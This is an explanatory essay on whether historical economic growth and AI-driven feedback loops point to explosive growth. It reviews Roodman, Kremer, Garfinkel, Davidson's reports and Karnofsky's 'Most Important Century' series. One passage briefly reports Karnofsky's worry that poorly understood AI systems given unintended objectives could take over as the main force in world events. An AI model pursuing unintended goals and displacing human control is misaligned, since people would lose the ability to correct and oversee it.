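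The richest countries fit the model worst. Roodman used France to represent them, and its income per person was below the model's median at every date after 1870. Davidson considers this a bigger problem for the curve than slow world growth, because the leading economies have grown ten- to fifteenfold over about 120 years without their growth accelerating. He attributes this to the demographic transition, after which higher output no longer led to more people, and which had already happened in these countries by the start of that period. The explanation fits, but it means that the curve describes conditions that ended more than a century ago.

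### Five regions that couldn't share ideas

A better test of the cause would compare places with large and small populations to see whether the large ones had more ideas. Modern countries are no use for this because they copy each other's ideas. Davidson quotes the economist Charles Jones, who pointed out that Belgium's growth does not come mainly from ideas invented by Belgians.

Michael Kremer got around the problem in a 1993 paper on population growth over the last million years. He compared five regions that had lost contact with one another by about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, a small island off Tasmania. All five were populated by hunter-gatherers at the start. By 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by level of technology as they had by initial population, with Eurasia at the top and Flinders Island at the bottom.

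Five regions can be ranked in 120 orders, so if population had nothing to do with technology, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance less than 1% of the time. Unlike Roodman's curve, Kremer's comparison also gives evidence about the cause of growth, because population is what differs between the regions.

But Davidson notes that Eurasia also seems to have had more plants and animals suitable for farming than Australia, which alone might have given it an earlier start. A larger landmass feeds more people and is also likely to contain more useful species, and five cases are too few to separate these effects. Roodman considered testing his model on separate regions but gave up because Eurasia dominates the world total and there are too few figures for the Americas.

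Kremer's ranking also can't show that growth was speeding up all along. The regions would have ended up in the same order if larger populations were simply more likely to stumble on farming, and farming raised growth permanently in a single step. The ranking does support the claim that larger populations produce more ideas.

### Steps instead of a curve

Ben Garfinkel, who later reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, examined the evidence for smooth acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He pointed out that Roodman had mostly compared accelerating growth with a constant growth rate. The more serious alternative is that growth stayed slow until the centuries around the industrial revolution and then rose once.

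Garfinkel reviewed several sets of estimates, including recent archaeological ones that he believed economists had not yet analysed, and found almost no evidence that modern acceleration continued an older trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE all came from one speculative paragraph in an earlier book. The best-grounded data were, if anything, slightly at odds with smooth acceleration. He also thought Kremer's model overstated innovation's role in early growth and might not predict acceleration at all if economists estimated one of its main parameters from more recent data.

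McEvedy and Jones wrote of their early figures that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Different authors' estimates rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that this is largely because the authors copied and adjusted one another's work.

An error in one population estimate can reverse the apparent trend in growth. McEvedy and Jones put the world's population at about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500. On those numbers, it doubled about every 1,850 years in the first period and every 1,130 years in the second, so growth sped up. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, which is 50% higher, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, so growth slowed down.

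One commenter on Garfinkel's post accepted this point but still preferred the smooth curve. The commenter argued that throwing out unreliable data removes evidence on both sides, because the figures for 1 to 1500, which show slower growth than the curve implies, were also among the main evidence against smooth acceleration. After 1500, where the data are better, growth clearly kept rising, and a model with a few fixed growth rates fits that rise badly despite having more parameters. Another commenter found the argument from simplicity weak, because there are concrete accounts of what caused particular jumps but only vague ones of how continuous acceleration worked.

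Robin Hanson's version of the step theory, published in 2000, shows how jumps can arise without ideas feedback. He modelled world output over two million years as a sum of several parts, each growing at its own constant rate. The fast-growing parts were there from the beginning but too small to notice. Suppose nearly all of an economy grows at 0.1% a year and one millionth of it grows at 3%. The small part takes about 475 years to catch up with the rest. Growth of the total then climbs from about 0.4% to 2.7% in roughly 150 years, although neither part has sped up. Someone who saw only the total could easily mistake this for feedback.

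Such a changeover can be slow, so both accounts predict steadily rising growth between 1500 and 1900. They differ only over the period before 1500, for which the figures are too poor to choose between them. Garfinkel also set out to test a stricter claim than Roodman's, that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy, which would mean a B of 1 rather than 0.55. Evidence against exact proportionality therefore doesn't rule out Roodman's gentler curve. But Garfinkel's broader finding, that there is no clear sign of acceleration before modern times, counts against both claims.

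Davidson conceded that growth might have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600 CE, which would undermine the empirical support for the curve. His own checks had suggested that growth accelerated before the industrial revolution, but he noted that Garfinkel had reached the opposite conclusion after a longer analysis, and he listed the disagreement as a subject for further research. He still thought the feedback had probably played an important part, alongside structural changes around the industrial revolution.

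### Starting from today's growth rate

In Roodman's model, current growth is already about 7%, but the actual rate is about 3%. Davidson therefore built a variant, the "growth multiplier" model, which starts from the actual rate and keeps the historical tendency of growth to rise with the size of the economy.

This delays the median first year of explosive growth from 2043 to 2082 and widens the 80% range to 2035–2870. Most of the delay follows from Roodman's own equation. If B is 0.55 and δ is ignored, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. Starting from 2019, growth of 7% leaves 26 years, so output would become infinite in 2045. Growth of 3% leaves about 60 years, and growth would pass 30% about six years before output becomes infinite, around 2073.

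Davidson then gave less weight to older data because the causes of growth may have changed. In his preferred version, a figure for 1820 counts about half as much as a current one, and a figure for 3000 BCE about a quarter. The median date for explosive growth moved to about 2090, with a 10% chance by 2040. He suggested a further delay for anyone who expects AI to have no effect on growth for some time. If it has no effect for thirty years, the median becomes about 2110.

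Davidson trusted the growth multiplier model more than Roodman's as a projection from past data alone. If highly capable AI arrives, he would expect growth somewhere between the two models' projections, and if it does not, he would use economists' ordinary forecasts. He therefore doesn't treat either curve as a forecast of what will happen by default. The dates also depend much more on the choice of model than on the disputed ancient data, since correcting the starting growth rate moved the median by about forty years.

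### What rests on the history

In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky, who used Roodman's chart in his essays on this century, called the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. If better data ruled out the smooth curve, he would need a new extrapolation, and he thought Hanson's was the best available. It also predicts a dramatic speed-up within about a century, though growth might reach its limits a little later, possibly in the next century. He expected his other conclusions to "still look about right", with somewhat weaker arguments behind them.

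Hanson's forecast is a weak replacement because it is based on only two transitions, the farming and industrial revolutions, and perhaps a third, earlier one. Karnofsky partly admits this weakness when he says there is no strong reason for growth modes to follow a regular pattern.

The argument that capital could replace labour doesn't depend on the ancient record. It rests on modern estimates of capital's share of income, Bloom and colleagues' measurements of the difficulty of research, and an assumption about what machines will be able to do. None of these would change if growth was flat until 1500.

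The history still matters as a test. The period before 1880 is the only one in which all the main inputs, including people, are supposed to have grown with output. The equations that predict an explosion with AI imply that growth should have sped up then, so evidence that it did not would be a reason to doubt them. Davidson's confidence in an explosion also came largely from how well idea-based growth theories explain the last 12,000 years, so his 60% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would cause an explosion should fall if Garfinkel is right. And his claim that AI would bring back an old pattern requires that pattern to have existed.

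Even if the feedback did exist, the modern numbers don't reproduce its strength. With the illustrative exponents for research, capital and labour that add up to 1.23, growth rises with GWP raised to the power 0.23/1.23, or about 0.19. GWP has grown about 46,000-fold since 10,000 BCE, which would have made growth about seven times faster. Growth actually rose at least a hundredfold, from under 0.03% a year to about 3%. Matching Roodman's exponent of 0.55 requires r, the return to research, to be about 1.3 instead of 0.33. Either returns to research were much higher in the past or, as Davidson suspects, one-off improvements caused much of the acceleration.

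That difference affects how fast AI could speed up growth. If growth starts at 3% a year and every input can again be accumulated, the feedback alone would take about 55 years to raise growth to 30% with a B of 0.55, and about 160 years with a B of 0.19. The direct boost from cheap robots would shorten both periods.

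## How did Karnofsky use the report to argue that this could be the most important century?

A few weeks after Davidson's report came out, Karnofsky used its feedback loop in a larger argument about the future of humanity. He published the argument in 2021 as eleven posts on his blog, Cold Takes, later collected as *The Most Important Century*. He argues that this could be the most important century humanity ever has. He thinks the most likely reason is that advanced AI will speed up growth and science so much that a deeply unfamiliar world arrives far sooner than most people imagine.

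Karnofsky gives "most important" two meanings. In the narrower one, people develop technologies this century that cause humans as we know them to stop being the main force in world events, so this century is the last chance to shape that change. In the wider one, whatever becomes the main force goes on to build stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, and events this century shape those civilisations too. He thinks it is very unclear whether any of this would be good.

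In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, an interview for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky explained why he wrote the series. He said Open Philanthropy was making very large decisions about money and talent based on a belief that nobody had set out in one place. The worldview reports covered the parts of the case for it, but they were dense, and readers could not easily see how the parts fitted together.

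In the interview, Karnofsky combined these ideas into three claims. First, humanity, or something descended from it, could eventually build a stable digital civilisation across the galaxy. Second, if growth switched from constant to accelerating, progress that might have taken 100,000 years could take ten, or even one. Third, AI that could cause this switch looks likely to arrive this century. The rest of the series responds to readers who find these claims too strange to believe.

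Karnofsky uses Davidson's report to support his claim about speed and part of his answer to disbelief. His forecast of when AI will arrive comes mainly from Cotra. In his summary of the series, *The "most important century" blog post series*, Karnofsky claims almost no originality. He credits Open Philanthropy's analysts, "especially" Davidson and Cotra, and years of conversation with others, including Carl Shulman, who reviewed Davidson's drafts. It is therefore unclear whether he first learned of the feedback loop from the report. He did take a chart, a table and some conclusions from it, which he cited or quoted in several posts.

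### A machine that copies people

In *The Duplicator*, published in July 2021, Karnofsky imagined a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. A person walks in and two identical adults walk out with the same memories. Anyone can make as many copies as they like, though each one costs something. Some copies of Jennifer Doudna, who won a Nobel Prize for her work on gene editing, could run every experiment she has no time for, and other copies could retrain as physicists.

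That would make the economy more productive, but Karnofsky thinks the larger effect would come through the feedback loop between ideas, output and people. He illustrates the loop with corn. Two people live on two units of food, and each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so it rises to eight units, enough to feed eight people. Each of those eight also has an idea, but ideas have become harder to find, so each one raises the harvest by only 50%. The harvest still reaches 205 units. This result depends on how fast ideas lose their value. The first round multiplied the harvest by four, and the second would have multiplied it by less if each of the eight ideas had added less than about 19%.

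Karnofsky reproduced a chart from Davidson's report to show what accelerating growth would look like over the coming decades. He cited the report as the detailed defence of the claim that growth models containing the whole loop predict acceleration. His table of three periods also follows Davidson's closely. The loops in the first two rows are almost word for word the same, and the third row has the Duplicator in place of Davidson's AI robots.

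Karnofsky left out the column that records whether total labour is accumulable, although the loop only works if output can buy more workers. He includes this condition elsewhere, by giving each copy a price and by warning in a footnote that growth models often omit the step from output to people. He also writes that growth has been constant "over the last few hundred years", whereas Davidson found that it seems to have risen from 1500 to 1900 and has been steady only since. If anything, this slip weakens Karnofsky's own case, because a longer steady period makes a return to acceleration look less likely.

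In a footnote, Karnofsky gives a numerical example in which a hundred people produce 100 units a year, one each. Every ten units are enough to make one more copy of a person, and the hundred people have five new ideas, which raise productivity by 5%. In the second year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units. Karnofsky ran this forward until the numbers were too large for his spreadsheet. When he instead made the population grow exponentially regardless of output, the spreadsheet handled about 1,000 simulated years without trouble.

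The table below reworks the example in three ways. In the first, the number of ideas rises in proportion to the number of people, and each idea permanently raises productivity by 1%. In the second, ideas get harder to find at the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated for the US economy (a φ of −2.1). In the third, the number of people grows by 10% a year and productivity by 5% a year, regardless of output.

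| Year | Output pays for copies, ideas stay easy | Output pays for copies, ideas get harder | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 189 | 180 | 178 |
| 10 | 607 | 409 | 366 |
| 15 | 6,429 | 1,062 | 752 |
| 20 | about 8 billion | 3,351 | 1,545 |

If ideas get harder to find, growth still explodes, but it passes 30% in the twenty-second year instead of the tenth. The three versions are hard to tell apart for the first five years, so an economy in which the loop had just restarted would look much like one in which it hadn't.

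The example also makes the Duplicator look more powerful by assuming that the hundred people spend everything they produce on copies and nothing on food, and that a copy costs only ten years of one worker's output. Under these assumptions, the economy grows by 15.5% in its first year, before any feedback takes effect. If a copy cost 100 years of one worker's output, the population would rise by 1% that year instead of 10%.

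### From copied people to automated science

Karnofsky then replaced the imaginary machine with technologies he considers achievable. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes detailed computer simulations of people. They could copy themselves as easily as any other software, run thousands of times faster than human brains, or make temporary copies to try several approaches to a problem and keep the best. They would have no bodies, but he thinks they could do everything needed to multiply: design better chips and solar panels, and direct the robots that mine metal and run factories. He cites Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* for several details, so this part of the series draws more on Hanson than on Davidson.

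Karnofsky presented the AI version of the argument in August, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*. He coined the name PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", to describe AI, whether one system or many, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He wanted something narrower than "artificial general intelligence", a term he thought carried unnecessary baggage. He imagined developers training some systems to write papers, others to find errors in them, and others to manage the work, until together the systems could do all the research tasks that had needed a person.

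PASTA systems could restart the loop because their ideas would include ways to make more and better PASTA systems. Today's computers contribute to research too, but the number of people still limits its pace, and that number grows slowly. Karnofsky also worried that developers would understand these systems poorly and might give them objectives that nobody intended. The systems could then become the main force in world events, which connects his argument about growth to the danger of AI.

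But Davidson's report supports Karnofsky's argument about PASTA less than his argument about the Duplicator. Copied people and Davidson's robots can both do any job. PASTA does research, and in Davidson's models automating research alone doesn't make growth accelerate if φ has the value that Bloom and colleagues estimated.

In his summary of the series, Karnofsky writes that standard growth models imply that fully automating innovation would send productivity to infinity this century. The models in Davidson's appendix don't imply that. Karnofsky is more careful in a footnote to his note on historical growth, where he says that most models predict an explosion if machines take over both research and the production of goods. He adds that he thinks automating research alone would be enough, and refers readers to Davidson's discussion. Davidson did expect it to be enough, mainly because AI scientists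 would work out how to automate everything else, but that reason comes from outside the growth models.

### Why growth cannot stay at 2%

Karnofsky's next argument, in *This Can't Go On*, is independent of Davidson's report and adapts a calculation from the blog Overcoming Bias. If the world economy kept growing by 2% a year, it would double about every 35 years and be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy.

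Karnofsky concludes that the present rate of growth must end in one of three ways. Growth could fade to nothing (stagnation), speed up until the economy reaches its limits (explosion), or stop because of a catastrophe (collapse). An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most about 20 years.

The number of atoms may not limit economic output, because output measures value, and people might come to value the same matter far more highly, as they do when someone writes a better song. Karnofsky doesn't rule this out, but thinks that getting several world economies' worth of value from every atom would require a more radical change in human life than any in history so far. He later wrote a follow-up post for readers who still weren't convinced.

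Even if Karnofsky is right, the calculation has almost no bearing on the next eighty years. Growth of 2% could continue for many centuries past 2100 and still end well before 8,200 years have passed. The argument does show that fast growth can last for only a small part of any long history. Only about 80 more centuries could grow as fast as this one, so ours must be one of the fastest-growing there will ever be.

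Davidson expected economic growth to stagnate or explode because of a coming slowdown in population growth, which would take effect within decades. But he also gave a one in four chance that economic growth stays in its recent range until 2100, a possibility that Karnofsky's three endings can obscure.

### The reply to "that's too wild"

Karnofsky used the report a second time in August, in his post on the burden of proof. He suggested that people who call a claim "too wild" usually have in mind a simple view of the matter that makes the claim very unlikely. For instance, most start-ups don't become Google, so a founder who predicts that theirs will needs unusually good evidence. Karnofsky set out several such views of his own thesis and asked how much evidence it would take to overcome each.

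The objection that had troubled Karnofsky most was based on the number of centuries. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on the definition. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that any particular century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. If civilisation lasts billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

Karnofsky replies that people living at the start of such a long future are already in an unusual position. If humanity is going to launch a galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100,000 years, each of those 1,000 centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it does so. He admits that his own estimate is still about a hundred times higher than this. To justify the difference, he points to how fast the economy has grown in the last two centuries and how recently people started building AI.

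Another version of the complaint is that the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone remembers, while PASTA might imply growth of 100% a year or more. Karnofsky calls this view reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. In reply, he points to the acceleration of growth in the long historical record, including Roodman's projection, and suggests that the steady growth of the last two centuries could be a "blip". He then quotes Davidson's conclusions that economics gives no good reason to dismiss transformative AI this century, and that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible.

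Karnofsky doesn't need Roodman's smooth curve to argue that growth can change radically. In his note on historical growth, he says a history of sudden jumps would also show this, though he thinks the case would be a bit weaker.

In the same post, Karnofsky put his own probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. If it arrives, he gave at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he gave at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them could create a stable galaxy-wide civilisation. Multiplying two thirds by a half gives 33%, and halving again gives 17%. These roughly match his overall estimate for the thesis, which is 15–30% depending on the meaning of "most important".

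| Question | Karnofsky | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by 2036 | More than 10% | 8%, from the sunrise method alone |
| Advanced AI by 2060 | About 50% | 13%, from the sunrise method alone |
| Advanced AI later this century | About two thirds by 2100 | About 45% by 2080, from all his evidence |
| What follows if it arrives | At least 50% that humans soon stop being the main force | About 60% that growth explodes |
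| Overall, this century | 15–30% that this is the most important century | About 30% that growth explodes |

Karnofsky and Davidson were forecasting somewhat different things, so their figures can be compared only roughly. A straight line between Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100 gives about 58% by 2080, compared with Davidson's 45%. Both relied most heavily on Cotra's work. In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky lists her estimates as about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100, alongside a survey of AI researchers that implies about 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. His own figures are close to both. Davidson's estimate was lower because he interpreted Cotra's framework more cautiously and combined it with the much lower figures from his own sunrise method.

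### What the economics can support

Davidson's finding removes an objection to Cotra's forecast but doesn't support her dates, so it can't raise Karnofsky's probabilities. Karnofsky's phrase "burden of proof" describes this use of the report correctly, and he says in the post that he is offering a perspective on that burden, not predicting when PASTA will arrive.

It is less clear how much the report reduces the burden of proof. Davidson gave explosive growth only a 2% chance if nobody develops AI powerful enough to drive it. Someone who knew all of economic history but had no opinion about AI would therefore still find Karnofsky's thesis very unlikely. The report helps persuade readers who already accept that machines might replace most workers this century, which a sceptic is likely to dispute.

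Karnofsky quotes the report's conclusion but leaves out Davidson's 30% probability of explosive growth. This avoids circular reasoning, because that figure already depends on Cotra's forecast. But his readers don't learn that Davidson gave a higher probability, about 40%, to growth below 1.5% a year.

The feedback loop supports Karnofsky's thesis more than the report's conclusion about economics does. Without an account of how AI would speed everything up, the arrival of AI this century would be one more important invention. The loop explains how a very distant future might come quickly. Davidson gives it about a 60% chance of working once virtual workers exist, which indicates how far to rely on it.

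If a growth explosion has a 60% chance, and humans can lose their central place only after one, Karnofsky's "at least 50%" requires at least a five-in-six chance that they lose it after an explosion. He could reply that they might lose it without an explosion, for example if AI systems gained control of weapons or energy while total output rose slowly.

Davidson and Karnofsky also have different speeds in mind. Davidson counted growth as explosive if it stayed above 30% a year for more than ten years. Ten years at 30% would multiply the economy by about fourteen, which is how much the average American income rose between 1870 and 2016. That would be an enormous change in a decade, but it would still leave people very far from settling the galaxy. At that rate, the economy would take about 600 years to reach the limit in Karnofsky's atom calculation.

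So the wider meaning of "most important" needs growth to keep accelerating far beyond Davidson's threshold, and he was deeply uncertain about what might stop it there. In Karnofsky's defence, this century would matter even if filling the galaxy took longer, as long as civilisation developed the technology to set out and settled who would control that technology.

### Critics of the series

The most useful challenge to the growth argument came from a critic on an online forum, who argued that people now produce far fewer new insights per head than they used to. Even a huge population of digital people might not cause explosive growth, the critic said, because most insights would already have been found. Karnofsky answered that the growth models he drew on already include this effect, and that the critic would need a specific, quantitative argument to show that it is strong enough to prevent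 an explosion.

The numbers support Karnofsky on machines that can do everything. With such machines, the loop fails only if r, the return to research, falls to about 0.1, so the critic would have to believe that research is about to become much harder than it has been even while it was already getting harder. The objection is much stronger against PASTA alone, because automated research without automated production needs a φ above zero, and the declining insights are evidence that φ is negative.

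The same critic pointed out that world output has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from about 6% to about 3%. In earlier history, three doublings had almost always brought faster growth, so growth may already have peaked. Karnofsky strongly agreed that this mattered, but said that he and the reports had acknowledged it by discussing the demographic transition and by presenting explosive growth as one possibility among several.

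He added that he would have written a very different series if growth had not slowed and each person still produced as many insights as ever. Instead, he thought that the broad trends made an explosion plausible without strongly implying it, and that the evidence about AI in particular, which came from the AI forecasts, took him above 50% for this century. He explained his reasoning more clearly here than in any single post in the series.

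The critic suspected that their real disagreement was about hardware, since digital minds need chips, which were improving more slowly than they used to. Slower progress in chips would delay the loop but wouldn't necessarily break it. In the hundred-person example, growth accelerates even though the price of a copy never falls. The loop would stop only if something prevented the economy from making more chips as it spent more on them.

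An academic who had read drafts of the series at Oxford argued in a longer critical essay that the thesis is too vague to test. Karnofsky, the academic wrote, never says how to measure a century's importance or how likely "could" means, and he gives his probabilities late and without a framework. The academic also objected to the argument that people should be more open to wild predictions because the times are wild. Great uncertainty about the future makes both early and late arrival of transformative AI more believable, so someone who predicts it by a certain date needs particularly good reasons for thinking it won't come later.

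That criticism is strongest against *This Can't Go On*, where Karnofsky shows that the present century is unusual but gives no reason why a century of fast growth should be more likely than others to produce transformative AI. The criticism is weaker against the Duplicator, where he does describe a mechanism, and against his chain of probabilities, which a reader can multiply and dispute. The complaint about his tone is partly a matter of taste, since he presents his ideas as strange throughout, and readers may see this as candour or as a way to head off doubt.

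### Who had checked the argument

Karnofsky was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which produced most of the reports he relied on, and he says so in the posts that summarise them. By his own account the organisation was already acting on the hypothesis when it began the research meant to test it. (He gave up the post in 2023 and joined the AI company Anthropic in 2025 to work on safety strategy.)

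In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky presents the programme as his colleagues doing everything they could to prove themselves wrong. They first tried the arguments on economists and AI researchers in conversation, but couldn't state them precisely enough for anyone to refute. So they wrote the reports, commissioned outside reviews, and published the arguments to attract better objections. Nobody had reviewed Roodman's paper, but economists had reviewed Davidson's report, which covers much of the same analysis.

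Karnofsky concludes that no expert consensus supports or contradicts his claims. On growth, he understates the disagreement. Davidson says that the views of the experts surveyed by Christensen and colleagues are in tension with explosive growth. The experts weren't asked about advanced AI, but the survey is the closest thing to an expert consensus on long-run growth that Davidson found.

Karnofsky agreed with sceptics that the discussion was too small, too homogeneous and too insular, but he disagreed that people should wait for a mature field of experts before acting. He argued that such a field might take decades to form, and that AI might not take that long. He also thought publicising the hypothesis made sense even for someone who only wanted to find out whether it was false, because it would attract stronger criticism as it became better known.

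### The last one per cent

In October 2021, after readers had responded, Karnofsky described what he then considered the weakest part of the series in *Weak point in "most important century"*. He had assumed that AI would be able to automate everything needed for scientific progress. AI that automated only 99% of it might have far less effect, because the remaining 1% could hold up the rest. The systems might propose experiments they couldn't run, or run them and then wait for regulators. Even a system that could do everything a scientist does might have to wait for slow experiments to finish. He added that the AI researchers whose forecasts he had cited might have been imagining AI slightly less capable than the word "every" in their survey question implied.

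He accepted nearly all of this but replied that AI needn't automate the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are plentiful. These would supply one another, so energy, materials and computing power could grow explosively even while people still did most other jobs.

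The list is plausible, but Karnofsky did not estimate how completely machines could take over any item on it, and each item includes mines, factories and physical tests. Davidson had left the same gap, saying he had spent very little time on what might hold growth back. Karnofsky still expected further study to support his view, partly because of many conversations with people he considered well informed. He admitted that this was less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could take over, which he hoped someone would eventually write.

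## How did the 2023 takeoff model turn the feedback into a forecast?

Karnofsky had hoped someone would work out in detail which activities AI could take over. Davidson took a different approach in his next report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He ranked all mental work by how much computing power it would take to train an AI to do it, then simulated how fast that computing power would grow once AI helped to produce more of it. He estimated that only about three years would separate AI that could do a fifth of the world's mental work from AI that could do all of it.

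The 2021 report asked whether AI could cause explosive growth. In the account of automation that Davidson trusted most, the answer depends heavily on how fast automation happens. If machines take over 90% of tasks and keep up with the people who do the rest, output per person rises about tenfold. That is growth of less than 0.8% a year if it takes 300 years, and 26% a year if it takes ten. Davidson makes the same comparison in the full *Takeoff speeds report* to answer readers who point out that people have already automated most of the work of 1700 without explosive growth.

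### What the clock measures

Davidson defines takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does, so it includes a plumber diagnosing a leak but not turning the wrench. Davidson weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020.

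"Readily" means that companies would profit from rearranging their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough chips to run enough copies of the AI to replace everyone doing those tasks. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half went to wages, so AI at the starting point could add something like $10 trillion a year.

Davidson admits that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought 5% might reflect a single success such as self-driving cars, and that by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had measured takeoff from human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. Davidson chose an earlier starting point because he thought the bigger disagreement was over how long AI would be hugely useful but still short of human ability.

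The model measures takeoff by what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Davidson calls this capabilities takeoff and distinguishes it from impact takeoff, which is how quickly AI changes the world. He suspected that impact takeoff mattered more, but forecasting it also requires guesses about regulation, factories and how fast firms reorganise.

### One scale for every AI system

Davidson started from Cotra's median estimate that training transformative AI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10³⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). He raised this to 10³⁶ because AI that can do every cognitive task is probably harder to build than AI that transforms the economy. The largest training run he knew of in July 2022 had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

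Better algorithms get more out of each FLOP, and Davidson counts them as if they were extra FLOP. The total is what he calls effective compute:

Effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

If researchers double the efficiency of the algorithms, chipmakers double the FLOP that a dollar buys and a company doubles its budget, effective compute rises eightfold. Because these three factors multiply, their continuous growth rates add. In one of Davidson's examples, spending grows at 30% a year, and algorithmic efficiency and FLOP per dollar each grow at 40%, for a total of 110%. At that rate, effective compute triples every year and takes about 13 years to rise a millionfold.

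The model represents all progress in AI as movement along this one line, which is a strong assumption. It implies that enough computing power would have produced human-level AI even with 2020 methods, and that every later discovery only reduces the computing power needed.

### How much harder is the last task than the first fifth?

Davidson calls the distance between his two milestones the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

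The main reason to expect a wide gap is that AI becomes good at some things long before others. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that going from 20% of language work to all of it would take two more improvements of that size, or about 100,000 times as much effective compute. A colleague had also extrapolated the scores of successive GPT models on standard tests, and the models seemed likely to master some tests with about 10,000 times less computation than others. Paid work is more varied than language tests, so the gap there should be wider.

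Comparisons with brains suggest a narrower gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger goes with about 4.5 extra IQ points. Davidson extrapolated this relationship, "heroically" in his own word, to a brain ten times larger, which would add about 110 points. That might take someone from being able to do very little paid work to nearly all of it. An AI model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training computation, so the gap would be a factor of about 100.

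Davidson saw the main weakness of this argument. It treats ability as a single quantity, even though a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers and someone with an IQ of 45 can't do that in their head. It also extrapolates from people whose brains differ by perhaps 10% to a difference of 1,000%, so it deserves little weight.

A better reason to expect a narrow gap is that automating a fifth of someone's job usually means reorganising the rest, which can take firms decades. If AI improves too quickly for firms to attempt this, it may be worth using only once it can do nearly the whole job, and by then it is close to being able to do every job.

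If effective compute grows about threefold a year, each factor of ten in the gap adds roughly two years to takeoff. Without any help from AI, a gap of 10 would take two years to cross and a gap of 100 million about sixteen.

### What happens when investors wake up

Davidson thought governments and companies in 2022 were badly underestimating AI. They were spending tens of billions of dollars a year on a technology he believed could add tens of trillions to output before it matched people at everything. His model therefore includes a "wake-up", after which investment grows faster. His best guess is that this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks.

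After wake-up, spending on the largest training run at first grows about 2.6-fold a year, mainly because developers devote a larger share of the world's chips to it. Once a single run uses about a tenth of them, that share stops rising. Spending then doubles only about every three years, the fastest Davidson thought the world could expand chip production. He based that pace on the time it takes to build a chip factory (two to five years), the recent growth of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and munitions output in the Second World War, which mostly grew by 20–45% a year.

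Research spending also grows faster. Davidson estimated how much this spending would improve chips and algorithms using the semi-endogenous growth model he had favoured in 2021. In that model, a technology's level doubles r times whenever the total research done on it doubles.

For chips, Davidson divided the growth rate of graphics processors' FLOP per dollar, about 28% a year from 2006 to 2022, by that of cumulative research spending, 5.4%, which gives an r of 5.2. For algorithms, he used ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The computation needed to reach a fixed score on it had been falling at a rate of 52% a year, while the number of researchers in the field grew by about 20%, so r was about 2.5. He halved this to 1.25, as Cotra had done with her own figure for software progress, because researchers can check their progress on ImageNet constantly and couldn't do that with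 a system nobody has built. Later researchers have re-estimated the software figure with better data.

For the economy as a whole, r is only about a third. On these numbers, the returns to research are about sixteen times as high in chips as in the average industry, and nearly four times as high in AI algorithms. That difference accounts for most of the model's forecast. It can't last, so Davidson has both values of r fall towards zero as chips and algorithms approach physical limits.

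The extra research takes effect slowly. Davidson guessed that growth in annual spending on chip research would rise from about 5% to 17% a year. But progress depends on the total of all past research, which is large compared with any one year's spending. After spending speeds up, that total takes about eight years to reach even 10% annual growth. He worried that this was too slow, since a sudden one-off jump in spending would shorten the delay. He called his numbers for this part of the model "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

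### When AI does half the work

So far only people do the research. The feedback enters when AI takes over some of their tasks, in chip design, in programming and in the economy generally. Davidson gives a formula for how much this raises output. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, output rises by at least

1/(1 − x)

and by at most

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how badly the remaining human tasks hold back the rest. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds. The exponent is then 3.

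If AI takes over half the tasks, output at least doubles, because people move to the other half and firms hand over a task only if AI can keep up with the people doing the rest.

Once a task is automated, though, firms can run far more AIs on it than there were ever people doing it. If AI produces ten times as much per task as the people do, total output rises to 4.6 times the original. If it produces a hundred times as much, total output rises to 6.6 times the original. Output never exceeds 8 times the original, however many AIs firms run, because people still do half the tasks at their own speed. By the same formula, automating 20% of tasks raises output between 1.25 and about 2 times, and automating 75% raises it between 4 and 64 times.

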